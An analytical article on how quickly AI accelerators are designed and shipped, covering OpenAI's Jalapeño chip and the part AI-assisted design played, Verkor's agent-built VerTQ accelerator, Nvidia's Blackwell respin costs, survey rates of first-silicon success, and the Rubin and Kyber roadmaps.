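OpenAI's reasons include close work between its software and hardware engineers. This could save design time because the people who run the models know which calculations, memory transfers and traffic patterns matter, so the architects guess less and change fewer requirements later. The better evidence that this collaboration helps comes from after tape-out. OpenAI has a simulator that predicts the chip's measured performance to within 5%, so programmers can judge their code without waiting for hardware. Within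 two months the team got three open-weight models, which anyone can download, running at high performance on the chip, although none had been in the original production plan. At some settings, throughput more than doubled in under two weeks.

SemiAnalysis takes this as a sign that OpenAI's software matured faster than Nvidia's for Rubin, a chip that taped out a month earlier. But Nvidia had not let SemiAnalysis run and publish tests in the same way, and a lack of published results is poor evidence of immature software. Quick bring-up shortens the period after first silicon, so it cannot explain the nine months before tape-out.

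### How much of the speed came from AI

OpenAI also credits its own models with speeding up parts of the design and optimisation, the explanation that attracted the most attention. In August it added that AI had let engineers explore more implementations and had shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told CNBC that how much the models shortened the timeline "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits.

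Brockman gave more detail in an interview with Business Insider. According to *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), a commentary on that interview, engineers gave the models components they had already optimised themselves, and the models used large amounts of computing power to search for better parameters. This took weeks off the schedule.

The illustrative schedule has sixteen months from architecture definition to tape-out, seven more than OpenAI's nine. Even if the search saved eight weeks, which is a generous reading, that would explain less than two of those seven months. Brockman may have been referring only to this use of AI. Help with verification could have saved more time, but OpenAI has not given a figure for it.

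Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, an article about OpenAI's head of hardware, reports that the company cut typical development timelines in half. That is about right if a typical design takes 18 months to reach tape-out and OpenAI's work is counted from February 2025, but it is not right for the project as a whole. The halving would also be the combined effect of Broadcom, money, software and AI, and these effects can't be separated because nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison.

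Other chip designers also have these tools, so AI is less likely to be the main reason for OpenAI's lead over them. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* lists five uses of AI at Nvidia: laying out components, designing arithmetic circuits, assisting engineers, verifying finished designs and exploring new layouts.

On the other hand, Jalapeño only shows what fairly old AI models could do. OpenAI began using GPT-4o on the design in early 2025 and the layout was finished that November, so no model from 2026 could have contributed to the A0 silicon. OpenAI's second chip is already deep in development. Its start and tape-out dates would give a better idea of what current models can do, though that project also benefits from an experienced team and existing software.

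### Smaller circuits are not a shorter schedule

The most concrete results from AI-assisted design are reductions in circuit area. OpenAI told SemiAnalysis that AI assistance had reduced the area of Jalapeño's SIMD units by 8% and that of its matrix engine by 10%. SIMD (single instruction, multiple data) units, also called vector units, apply one operation to many numbers at once. The blocks also improved in timing and power, but OpenAI did not give the exact conditions of the comparison.

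In November OpenAI published a fuller technical report. *AI开始优化自己的“大脑* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives the report's estimated reductions as about 13% for the vector unit and 10% for the matrix unit, and adds that tests on the finished silicon confirmed the improvements. The new figures cover only standard-cell area, the area of the small logic cells. The August figures may have included memory and other parts that the models did not shrink, which would explain the change from 8% to 13%, but OpenAI's reason for the change is not clear.

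The individual changes were local. In one multiplier, the models cut the cell area by about 15% and the delay from two clock cycles to one. In an adder, they saved a similar area, but the delay stayed at two cycles.

None of these percentages measures time. A wafer goes through the same steps in the fab whether a multiplier on it is large or small, and engineers have to verify the new multiplier just as they verified the old one. Smaller circuits usually make a chip better rather than quicker to produce. OpenAI writes that the savings allowed it to fit in more computing power "on schedule", which suggests that it used them to improve performance and kept the same date. OpenAI has not published how much of the die the blocks occupy, so the total space saved is unknown. If the matrix engine took up a third of the die, a 10% reduction in its area would free about 3% of the die.

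Smaller and faster blocks can still save time indirectly, because a block that fits its allotted space and meets its timing target does not need another round of physical design. The weeks that Brockman mentioned may have come from this, but one cannot calculate them from the percentages.

OpenAI's work with AMD comes closer to measuring time. Its models rewrote the RTL of important blocks in AMD's flagship GPU, which AMD's engineers had already heavily optimised, and improved combined measures of power, performance and area by up to 14%. OpenAI says this is about a year of ordinary progress made in under five months, or at least 2.4 times the usual pace. AMD has included some of the changes in designs it recently sent for manufacture. But this pace applies only to improving selected blocks, and a company with a fixed tape-out date would get a better GPU without getting it seven months sooner.

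### How far AI could shorten the whole project

Wang offers a way to turn faster stages into a saving for the whole project. His middle scenario for the next three to five years, with its 32% reduction in time, comes from this formula:

R = h + Σ (wᵢ / sᵢ)

R is the new duration of the project as a fraction of the old one. The old project has five stages, and wᵢ is the share of the time that stage i took, so the five shares add up to 1. The speed-up sᵢ is how many times faster that stage becomes, and Σ means the sum over all the stages. The last term, h, is the extra time the new way of working requires, also as a fraction of the old total. It includes, for example, the time needed to integrate new tools and keep track of what engineers have already checked.

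The table works through the middle scenario for a custom chip, from specification to a qualified device.

| Stage | Old share (w) | Speed-up (s) | New share (w/s) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and RTL | 15% | 4 | 3.8% | 11.2 points |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | 2 | 17.5% | 17.5 points |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.25 | 16.0% | 4.0 points |
| Fabrication, assembly and production test | 20% | 1.03 | 19.4% | 0.6 points |
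| Bring-up and qualification | 10% | 1.2 | 8.3% | 1.7 points |
| Extra work (h) | | | 3.0% | −3.0 points |
| **Total** | 100% | | **68.0%** | **32.0 points** |

R is therefore 0.68. Every input is hypothetical, and Wang warns that the shares are not industry medians. His cautious speed-ups give a saving of 14%, and his most optimistic ones give 50%. This range reflects three sets of assumptions and is not a margin of error.

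Even so, the formula shows that doubling the speed of verification saves more time than quadrupling the speed of specification and coding, because verification takes up more of the project. Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, has reported reaching validated RTL up to 50 times as fast in one demonstration. If all of specification, coding and verification went 50 times as fast and the rest of the middle scenario stayed the same, R would be 0.48, so the project would be about twice as fast. If everything before fabrication took no time, R would still be 0.31.

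Those savings would be smaller for a project like Jalapeño because Wang measures only the time to a qualified device. In his example, 30% of the time comes after tape-out, compared with 61% for Jalapeño (25 of 41 months) on OpenAI's current plans. Suppose that without its various advantages OpenAI would have needed 16 months to get from initial design to tape-out, as in the illustrative schedule. The project would then have lasted 48 months instead of 41, so a design phase 44% shorter would have saved 15% of the total. If OpenAI counted its nine months from the first RTL, the comparable figure is 12 months and the saving falls to 7%. Both estimates count the entire difference as time saved by faster design, but AI accounted for perhaps a few weeks of it.

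The formula omits some factors that could make its result too high or too low. It treats the stages as a sequence, but real teams overlap them, so a faster stage saves nothing if its output waits for something slower. Designers may also respond to better tools by attempting more complicated chips, much as OpenAI used its smaller circuits to add computing power. Leaving out respins could skew the result in the other direction. Wang handles these separately, multiplying the chance of each respin by the delay it causes, and thinks avoiding them may matter more than speeding up any stage. For instance, if better verification cut the chance of an eight-month respin from 80% to 40%, the expected saving would be 3.2 months.

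### What an AI agent built in 80 hours

The evidence of rapid progress is strongest for the early stages. In December 2025, an AI agent system from the company Verkor built a simple processor core in about 12 hours. *Design Conductor 2.0*, published in May 2026, describes a new version that uses models from April 2026 and can handle tasks 80 times as large. The new version designed VerTQ, an accelerator for language models, in about 80 hours.

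VerTQ addresses a shortage of memory. As a language model produces text, it stores data about the preceding text in the KV cache, which grows as the text gets longer. In March 2026, Google announced TurboQuant, an algorithm for compressing this cache. VerTQ implements TurboQuant in hardware, shrinks the cache by a factor of 4.3, and does part of the model's calculations directly on the compressed data.

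Verkor's engineers gave the system about a page of instructions, the published description of TurboQuant and an existing software version of it. The agents then chose an architecture, wrote the RTL and its tests, connected the design to standard inference software, and did the synthesis, placement and routing without further help. They also found and corrected their own mistake in a circuit that computes exponentials. The finished design has 5,129 floating-point units.

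This is a much larger part of the design process than the search for better parameters on Jalapeño, but the result was a layout for a reprogrammable FPGA, not new silicon. The tests Verkor describes took place in simulation. The company estimates that VerTQ would occupy 5.7 square millimetres on TSMC's 16-nanometre process. Jalapeño's compute die is about 150 times that size, on a process that packs circuits far more densely.

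Verification was also much lighter than a manufactured chip would need. Verkor had few simulation servers, so the full test with a real language model covered a context of only 64 tokens, the small pieces of text that such models process. The paper suggests that an emulator or a server farm would allow tests at around 32,000 tokens. The instructions also told the agents to leave out all error handling. These shortcuts are tolerable in an FPGA prototype because a user can load a corrected design the next day. If VerTQ were made as its own chip on a leading process, it would need a mask set and about four months in the fab before anyone could test it, and any logic error could mean repeating both.

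## Nvidia's Blackwell flaw and the cost of a respin

In 2024 Nvidia had to replace masks for its Blackwell GPU, which succeeded Hopper as its main data-centre accelerator. The chip's logic was correct, but its yield was too low, with too few working chips on each wafer. Nvidia reports to investors every quarter, so the main dates and some idea of the cost are public.

### From the first samples to the ramp

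Nvidia sent customers the first Blackwell samples in its second fiscal quarter, which ended on 28 July 2024. A few days later it warned Microsoft of a delay to the most advanced models. On 3 August, Wong (2024), in *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more*, relayed a report from The Information that design flaws would delay the chips by three months or more and that large shipments would not begin until the first quarter of 2025. The Information's sources were unnamed people who helped produce the chip and its servers. Nvidia replied that production was "on track to ramp" later that year.

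On 28 August, in its finance chief's commentary on the quarter, Nvidia (2024) confirmed that it had changed the GPU's mask to improve production yield. In the fourth quarter, it planned to start ramping up production and ship several billion dollars' worth of Blackwell products. Fierce Sensors reported that Jensen Huang, the chief executive, told analysts the mask change was complete and had required no functional changes. In October, Huang publicly acknowledged that a design flaw had lowered the yield and that the fault was entirely Nvidia's.

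Nvidia shipped 13,000 sample GPUs in the quarter ending in late October, and Blackwell was in full production by the November earnings call, according to Nvidia's *Earnings Call Transcript*. TechTarget's *Nvidia reports strong Q4, prepares for new AI GPUs* dates the release to early December. By 26 January 2025, Nvidia had taken in $11.0 billion in Blackwell revenue, well above its August forecast. Constellation Research's *Nvidia strong Q4, outlook eases AI infrastructure spending fears for now* quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, calling this the fastest product ramp in the company's history.

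### Whether the delay was three months

The length of the delay depends on which shipping plan is used as the baseline. Nvidia had promised only to begin shipments in the second half of the year (Fortune, 2024), so the December release was late in that period but still within it. CRN's *Nvidia*, an article on the August results, mentions a report that the first Blackwell design had moved from the third quarter to the fourth. Against a third-quarter plan, the slip was between about two months, if Nvidia had meant to ship at the end of September, and about five, if it had meant to ship at the start of July. "Three months or more" fits that range, but Nvidia has not published the internal date needed to confirm it.

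Nvidia's fiscal fourth quarter ran from 28 October 2024 to 26 January 2025, so it included nearly four weeks of calendar 2025. Nvidia could therefore start its ramp in "the fourth quarter", as promised, while some customers received their first large deliveries in January, as The Information had predicted. The prediction was probably still a little too pessimistic, since Nvidia is unlikely to have shipped nearly all of that $11.0 billion in 26 days.

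### What the low yield cost

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, fell from 78.4% to 75.1% in the quarter before it announced the mask change. On revenue of $30.0 billion, that fall equals about $1 billion. Nvidia attributes it mainly to provisions for low-yielding Blackwell material, which are accounting charges for stock it doesn't expect to sell at full value, and to a larger share of new products in its data-centre sales. Nvidia doesn't separate the two causes, so $1 billion is only a rough upper limit on the provisions for Blackwell material.

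Nvidia incurred this cost because it committed to material before solving the yield problem. Starting production wafers before qualification, as in the illustrative schedule, carries the same kind of risk.

### Why a working chip can need new masks

A design is functional if a well-made copy of the chip does what the RTL specifies, but a functional design can still have a low yield. A wire may be so narrow that ordinary variation in the fab breaks it on many chips. A joint may crack as the package heats up, or a signal may have so little time to spare that it arrives late on all but the fastest chips. Logic simulation can't find these faults because the logic is correct. Customers may not notice them in samples either, since a company can test its first chips and send out only the good ones.

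Nvidia has not disclosed Blackwell's yield, so the yields in this example are hypothetical. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 60 dies of the largest size a lithography machine can print. At a yield of 30%, Nvidia would get 18 good dies from each wafer. New masks that raised the yield to 60% would double that to 36 and halve the silicon cost of each good die. If the foundry had no spare capacity, new masks would also be the only quick way to double output.

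If a wafer costs $20,000, a $30 million mask set would pay for itself once the higher yield had saved 1,500 wafers, about 1% of TSMC's monthly capacity for 3-nanometre wafers. Any large programme would save that many quickly.

The loss is greater when a fault appears only after packaging, because each failure can also waste HBM and a good neighbouring die. Blackwell joins two large compute dies in one package. If 80% of the dies were good and testing could not catch the bad ones before assembly, only 64% of the packages would have two good dies.

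### Changes to the metal layers and full revisions

A fab makes a chip's transistors first, then stacks more than a dozen layers of metal wiring above them, from the finest wires at the bottom to the widest at the top. The price and speed of a respin depend on how far down the change reaches.

If the fault is in the upper wiring, the company needs new masks only for the layers it changes. It can also save fabrication time if it has asked the foundry to hold back some wafers with the transistors and lower wiring complete. The foundry finishes those wafers with the new masks. It can't fix wafers that have already passed the faulty layer, because it can't strip and rebuild their wiring. Designers scatter spare logic gates across the chip so that they can later fix a small logic error by wiring one in.

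A full-layer revision lets engineers move blocks, resize transistors and add circuits. But the company has to buy a complete mask set and start again from bare silicon, so it can't use any partly processed wafers for the new version.

The table compares a full revision with an upper-layer change. The times for the full revision come from the illustrative schedule. The $5 million is an assumption because foundries keep the prices of individual masks private. All the times for the upper-layer change are also assumptions.

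| | Upper metal layers only | Full-layer revision |
|---|---|---|
| Usual name of the new stepping | A1 | B0 |
| Cost of new masks | $5 million | $30 million |
| Mask making | 0.5 months | 1 month |
| Fabrication | 2 months, from held wafers | 4 months |
| Packaging | 1 month | 1 month |
| Bring-up | 1 month | 2 months |
| **Time added** | **4.5 months** | **8 months** |

Neither total includes extra time for the redesign, on the assumption that engineers work out the fix while they are still testing the old silicon. That assumption would not hold for a fault that takes months to diagnose.

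Nvidia has not said publicly which layers it changed in Blackwell. The release in early December came only 14 weeks after Nvidia announced that the change was complete. A full-layer revision that entered the fab in late August would normally have produced its first packages in late January, so a change to the upper wiring is more likely. A full-layer revision is still possible, because Nvidia may have started wafers with the new masks some weeks before it told investors.

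### A formula for the cost of a respin

A simple formula covers the main costs:

C = M + T × (E + V)

C is the total cost, M is the price of the new masks, and T is the delay in months. E is the monthly cost of keeping the engineering team on the project, and V is the value the company loses each month without the chip.

Consider a large company with a custom accelerator on a 2-nanometre process. The inputs are:

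- **Masks:** $30 million for a full set, the lower end of the estimate in *Design Conductor 2.0*.
- **Engineering:** $15 million a month. The same paper puts a leading-edge project at more than $400 million over 18 to 36 months, which works out at $11 million to $22 million a month. That total includes more than salaries, and some of the team could move to the next chip, so $15 million may be too high.
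- **Lost value:** $100 million a month. This assumes that the company meant to install 10,000 chips a month and that each would have saved it $10,000 compared with buying a GPU.

| Cost | Upper metal layers only (4.5 months) | Full-layer revision (8 months) |
|---|---|---|
| New masks | $5 million | $30 million |
| Engineering | $68 million | $120 million |
| Lost value | $450 million | $800 million |
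| **Total** | **$523 million** | **$950 million** |

Lost value makes up 84% of the cost of the full revision, and the masks make up 3%. The upper-layer fix costs $427 million less, with $25 million of the savings coming from the masks and the rest from the shorter delay.

For a smaller programme making fewer than about 1,900 chips a month, the lost value would be less than the combined cost of masks and engineering. Masks would still rarely be the largest item, because at $15 million a month the engineers cost more than a full mask set after two months. Even if $30 million is a small share of the total, it may matter more to a start-up that doesn't have it to spend.

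V is the hardest input to estimate, because sales delayed by a late chip are not always lost. Blackwell brought in about $3.7 billion a month in its first quarter of volume shipments, but a three-month delay cost Nvidia less than three times that amount, because customers had few alternatives and many waited, and Nvidia expected to sell more Hopper GPUs in the meantime. If Nvidia permanently lost only 5% of that monthly revenue, it would still lose about $180 million a month, six times the price of a 2-nanometre mask set.

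The formula also leaves out scrapped stock. A company that finds a fault before production starts has little to scrap, but Nvidia found its fault after production had started, and its write-off may have been larger than all the costs in the example above combined.

A company can use the same numbers to decide when to tape out. In the example, another month of verification would cost $115 million in engineering and lost value. If the alternative is a full-layer respin at $950 million, the extra month pays only if it lowers the chance of that respin by more than 12 percentage points. For the cheaper upper-layer respin, the threshold is 22 points. Early months of verification easily meet the threshold, but late ones may not, so a team can sensibly tape out a design it expects to revise.

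Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers allow for as many as four respins. According to the article, big companies designing advanced chips for their own use often budget for a respin from the start.

### How common respins are

The most widely quoted figures come from the Siemens EDA survey cited in the first section, which the Wilson Research Group carries out every two years. The table shows its results for projects designing ordinary chips, not FPGAs. Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist in charge of the study, gave the long-run figures to Semiconductor Engineering.

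| Survey | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run level | About 30% | About two-thirds |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | Most |

Siemens (2016) describes first-silicon success in terms of the number of spins between the start of a project and final production, where a spin is one pass from tape-out through the fab. A chip therefore counts as a success only if its first version goes into production. Blackwell would have failed by this measure, although its first silicon worked. A planned second version also counts against a project, even if it is meant to improve the chip, as with Jalapeño's B0 stepping, which has better performance per watt.

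In 2024 a quarter of projects were on time or early, but only 14% succeeded with first silicon. If the same people answered both questions, at least 11% of projects kept to their schedule despite needing more than one spin, presumably because they had allowed time for it. The other 75% were late, but a one-month slip counts the same as a one-year slip in that figure.

Synopsys' marketing guide *Mastering AI Chip Complexity* gives a lower figure for respins, stating that at least 58% of ASICs required one in 2024. A success rate of 14% seems to imply that 86% did. The two figures are far apart but do not strictly conflict, because 58% is a minimum.

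Planned respins probably don't explain the difference, since Synopsys's own user survey lists them among the causes of respins. Missing answers could explain more of it. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* acknowledges that many participants skipped certain questions in 2024. If a large share skipped this one, it would be wrong to assume that everyone outside the 14% had needed a respin. The two companies may also have counted different kinds of projects. For planning, it is safest to assume that more than half of chip projects, and possibly far more, need at least one respin.

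Synopsys and Siemens both sell verification tools, and alarming failure rates help them sell more. Siemens' *Industry Data and Surveys* calls the Wilson study "vendor-independent", but Siemens commissions it and Foster, a Siemens employee, writes up the results. This is a reason to put less weight on the most dramatic comparisons, though it doesn't make the answers false. Comparisons that span the change in survey method need particular caution. Until 2022 Siemens recruited participants from industry lists, including the membership of its own training site, and since 2024 it has used an outside sample provider. Siemens warns that results from before and after the change are not equivalent. Some of the fall from 24% to 14% may therefore be due to a change in who answered.

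The fall from 14% to 5% is harder to dismiss, because the 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same method and far fewer participants skipped questions in 2026. But the sample is small, so 5% is only 16 people.

Foster doubts that the decline has one cause. Logic errors still matter a great deal, but Siemens EDA also found problems with firmware, security, power and timing. Matt Graham of Cadence, another maker of design tools, told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies have gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring enough people. This seems plausible, and it would mean that part of the decline comes from understaffing rather than from the chips themselves.

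None of these percentages is specific to AI accelerators, but the rate for custom accelerators is probably no better than average. The 2026 survey had especially strong participation from people working on processors, GPUs and AI accelerators. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline has been especially sharp among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the large cloud providers.

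The illustrative schedule reaches full volume in month 36 only because it leaves out respins. If the chance of needing one is between 58% and 95%, and each adds 4.5 to 8 months, the average delay is roughly three to eight months. A realistic plan would put full volume between months 39 and 44, or later if the second version also needed a fix.

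## Nvidia's yearly releases from Blackwell to Rubin Ultra

An eight-month respin is especially awkward for a company that has promised a new release every year. Nvidia used to release a new data-centre architecture every two years, with Ampere in 2020, Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024. In June 2024, before Blackwell had shipped, Jensen Huang, then chief executive, presented a yearly roadmap with Blackwell in 2024, Blackwell Ultra in 2025, Rubin in 2026 and Rubin Ultra in 2027.

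### How a three-year project fits a yearly release

Like Google with its TPUs, Nvidia can release a chip every year because its projects overlap. If each generation takes 36 months, as in the illustrative schedule, starting a new project every 12 months still yields a new chip each year.

| Generation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Architecture, RTL | Tape-out, first samples | Testing, ramp | On sale | On sale |
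| B | | Architecture, RTL | Tape-out, first samples | Testing, ramp | On sale |
| C | | | Architecture, RTL | Tape-out, first samples | Testing, ramp |
| D | | | | Architecture, RTL | Tape-out, first samples |
| E | | | | | Architecture, RTL |
| **In development** | **1** | **2** | **3** | **3** | **3** |

From the third year on, the company always has three generations in development, because each takes three years and a new one starts every year. The architects can move to the next generation while the layout engineers work on the current one, so the company does not need three complete teams. But if one group falls behind on a generation, it can also delay the next.

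The overlap also limits how much engineers can learn from one generation before they finish the next. The first samples of A arrive at the end of year 2, when B's engineers are still verifying their RTL and can easily correct a mistake the two designs share. A's first deployment comes at month 32, two months after B's tape-out. If a fault appears only in large installations, engineers can still fix it in C's design, but fixing it in B would require a respin. If A needs an eight-month respin, it reaches full volume only four months before B, and many customers may decide to wait for B.

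Nvidia also has to reserve wafers, memory and packaging for chips it has not finished designing. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) says the yearly cadence depends on thousands of engineers and a supply chain planned years ahead. Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company's purchase commitments had reached $390 billion by November 2026.

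Revising an existing design takes less work than creating a new one. Blackwell Ultra, for example, keeps the Blackwell architecture and adds memory and low-precision computing power. If a new architecture takes 36 months and a revision takes 18, a company that releases one or the other each year, alternating between them, has an average of 36/24 + 18/24 = 2.25 projects under way, instead of the three it would have if it released a new architecture every year. The 18 months is an assumption, since Nvidia does not publish how long its revisions take.

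Nvidia also added a product by licensing technology from the start-up Groq for $20 billion and hiring most of its staff. Less than four months after the deal was announced, Nvidia was adding Groq's third-generation inference chip to the Rubin product line, according to SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (2026). Groq had abandoned the second generation because its links could not reach their advertised speed. Nvidia's engineers had no part in designing the third-generation chip, so the four months reflect how quickly Nvidia could build a system around another company's nearly finished chip.

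### Whether the chips have kept to the roadmap

The table compares the June 2024 roadmap with the first fiscal quarter in which each product clearly sold in volume. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end in late January, April, July and October.

| Product | Year on the roadmap | First clear volume sales |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 2024 | November 2024 to January 2025 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | August to October 2025, or earlier |
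| Rubin | 2026 | August to October 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 | Planned for 2027 |

Blackwell arrived barely within the year Nvidia had given for it, after the mask change. The date for Blackwell Ultra comes from VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call. According to the summary, systems with the new chip had overtaken those with the original Blackwell, so sales must have started somewhat earlier. Rubin followed a year later, so all three chips arrived in the year Nvidia had given for them.

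New architectures, however, still come about every two years, with a revision in between. VectorShift counts the quarter that ended in October 2025 as Hopper's 13th, so its first was August to October 2022. Blackwell reached volume 27 months later, and Rubin 21 months after Blackwell. If Blackwell had arrived one quarter earlier, as Nvidia had reportedly planned, both gaps would have been 24 months. The next architecture, Feynman, is due in 2028, two years after Rubin. These dates contradict The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*, which calls Nvidia a company "that ships a new architecture every year".

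The revisions are still important products. Blackwell Ultra was outselling the original Blackwell within about nine months of the original's first volume sales, so customers evidently valued the improvement. But a competitor that takes three years to develop a chip should compare itself with Nvidia's architectures, which also take years, as well as with the yearly releases.

### Rubin from tape-out to volume

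Rubin shows how far apart the milestones of one chip can be. Shan and colleagues date the tape-out of its full CoWoS package to October 2025, but Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time* that Nvidia already had its first Rubin GPUs in its laboratories that month. Making the masks and wafers and packaging the chips takes about six months, so those GPUs cannot have come from a layout sent to the foundry in October.

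Nvidia may have sent the compute die to the foundry around April 2025 and completed the final package design later, or the laboratory chips may have been an earlier version that was revised for the October tape-out. Nvidia has not said which. The time from tape-out to first shipment was therefore ten months counting from October, or about 16 months counting from the probable date of the first die.

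The time from first silicon to shipment is more certain. Shan and colleagues wrote on 25 August 2026 that systems with Rubin GPUs and Nvidia's Vera processors were starting to ship, ten months after the first chips were in the laboratory. The illustrative schedule allows eight months for this. Wccftech reported that Nvidia had redesigned the heat spreader, the metal lid that carries heat away from the dies, and that this had delayed production, which may explain the difference. Nvidia had promised Rubin for the second half of 2026, so a delay of a few months could still fall within that period.

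For a period between those dates, Rubin was "in production" but customers did not have it. In early July, The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026) described Rubin as in full production, with shipments to eight cloud customers to begin in the autumn. Both could be true because production begins with wafers. A wafer would have had to enter the fab by about late March for the packaged chip to leave in late August. Reading "full production" as availability would therefore have put the systems months too early. The performance figures that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published in July still came from engineering samples.

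Nvidia announced on 17 November that its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack had shipped, and reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Rubin contributed nearly $20 billion of that in its first quarter of volume shipments, according to a translated transcript of the earnings call on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (*英伟达财报电话会*, 2026). Nvidia called it the fastest product ramp in its history, a claim it had also made about Blackwell.

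Rubin's revenue in its first volume quarter was almost twice the $11.0 billion Blackwell brought in during its own. But Nvidia has grown so much that Rubin made up only 17% of its revenue, compared with 28% of $39.3 billion for Blackwell. The ramp was very large, but revenue also depends on prices and on how much other equipment comes with each GPU, so these figures don't show how many more chips Nvidia delivered than in Blackwell's first quarter.

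Some evidence suggests that Nvidia could not make as many Rubin chips as buyers wanted. In late November the bank Nomura cut its estimate for Rubin and Rubin Ultra units in 2026 to 1.63 million and moved more deliveries into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). Nomura cited both production constraints and SpaceX's plans for more computing capacity, so manufacturing trouble was not the only reason for the change. If each unit is one GPU package, 1.63 million would fill about 22,600 racks of 72. Nomura expects 60,000 such racks for the year, so most would still contain Blackwell chips.

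Rubin has stayed on schedule and earned a record amount in its first quarter of volume sales, although Nvidia may deliver fewer units in 2026 than analysts expected.

### A smaller Rubin Ultra

Rubin Ultra was supposed to be a much larger change than Blackwell Ultra, although Nvidia's roadmap presented it as a revision. Rubin has two compute dies. The Rubin Ultra that Nvidia showed in March 2026 had four, along with a terabyte of HBM4E, the successor to HBM4, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia also planned a new package and a new rack, Kyber, for the chip.

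On 30 June, Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, relayed a report that Nvidia had dropped the four-die version over "manufacturing execution concerns". Such concerns are understandable because adding dies can lower the share of packages that work. If 80% of dies worked, as in the hypothetical Blackwell example, and bad dies could not be caught before assembly, the share of working packages would fall from 64% with two dies to 41% with four. Real tests catch most bad dies, but a larger package still has more joints that can fail.

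Reports differ on how much performance Nvidia will lose. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* reports that the two-die version has roughly half the real-world computing performance. Wccftech expected Nvidia to preserve the advertised performance by pairing the smaller packages on a board. Both can be right, since The Decoder compares single chips and Wccftech compares systems. But Nvidia would need twice as many packages to make up the difference, because a rack of 144 two-die packages holds 288 compute dies, compared with 576 for four-die packages.

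The change makes Rubin Ultra more like Blackwell Ultra, in that each has the same number of compute dies as its predecessor but better memory. That probably makes a 2027 release more achievable. It also shows that a company can keep to a yearly schedule by shipping a less ambitious chip, which can't be seen from release dates alone.

### The Kyber rack and its circuit board

Nvidia's current rack, called Oberon, links 72 GPUs closely enough for them to work as one machine. Kyber, a newer design, would link 144, and it holds its computing boards upright to fit more of them in. ServeTheHome's *The NVIDIA Rubin NVL576 Kyber Midplane is Huge* describes the 2025 prototype, in which a large circuit board called a midplane replaces the cartridge of cables that connects the GPUs in Oberon.

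In early July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped by more than 12 months, to 2028, because the midplane was still hard to manufacture. The firm's March description of the rack suggests why. Each of the 144 GPUs uses 72 pairs of copper connections to reach the switch chips, for a total of 10,368 pairs split between two midplanes. If each pair had a one-in-10,000 chance of a defect, only about 60% of the midplanes would be free of defects. The real defect rate is not public. A bad trace inside a board with many layers is also harder to replace than a bad cable.

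The design was also still changing. The 2025 prototype had four groups of 18 computing boards, while the 2026 version had two groups of 18 and twice as many GPUs on each board. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to change the design again for Rubin Ultra, and in March 2026 the planned launch was less than two years away.

Nvidia had a fallback, NVL72x2, that placed two Oberon racks back to back. According to The News International, cloud companies objected to its awkward layout and the work of operating it, and Nvidia cancelled it. SemiAnalysis also expected delays or very small volumes for NVL576, which joins eight Oberon racks with optical links. This was a smaller change, since the firm had already described NVL576 in March as a low-volume test system. Nvidia also used the name NVL576 in 2025 for a single Kyber rack, counting each of its 576 dies, according to heise online's *Kyber Rack*. The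 newer system has 576 GPU packages.

Nvidia replied that "our roadmap is intact". In Tokyo on 15 July, Huang told journalists that reports of manufacturing delays were "not true" (Hsiao 2026, *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*). But Shilov (2026) noted in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that Huang had not addressed the reported Kyber delay. Huang resigned in November. The finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive (Wheatley 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). In the November results, Kress said the roadmap was on track, and on the earnings call Nvidia again gave 2027 for Rubin Ultra and 2028 for Feynman.

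These replies can be accurate even if Kyber is late, because a chip roadmap does not depend on one rack. In March, before it reported any delay, SemiAnalysis had listed both Oberon and Kyber for Rubin Ultra. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that supply-chain sources in Taiwan also thought a Kyber delay was unlikely to change the chip roadmap. The evidence for a delay comes mainly from SemiAnalysis's detailed reporting, which Nvidia disputes. Kyber was not due until the second half of 2027, so Nvidia has not yet missed a public date. Still, a delay is more likely than not, because SemiAnalysis has given a specific explanation and Nvidia has not given a specific denial.

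### Why a rack can take longer than its chips

Reusing Blackwell's Oberon rack design did much to speed Rubin's deployment, because customers already had suitable power, cooling and procedures. Kerravala reports that the largest cloud companies brought Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for Grace Blackwell, the first generation in that rack. Practice and better software probably helped too, but the comparison suggests that a new rack can add weeks to installation even after the chips are ready.

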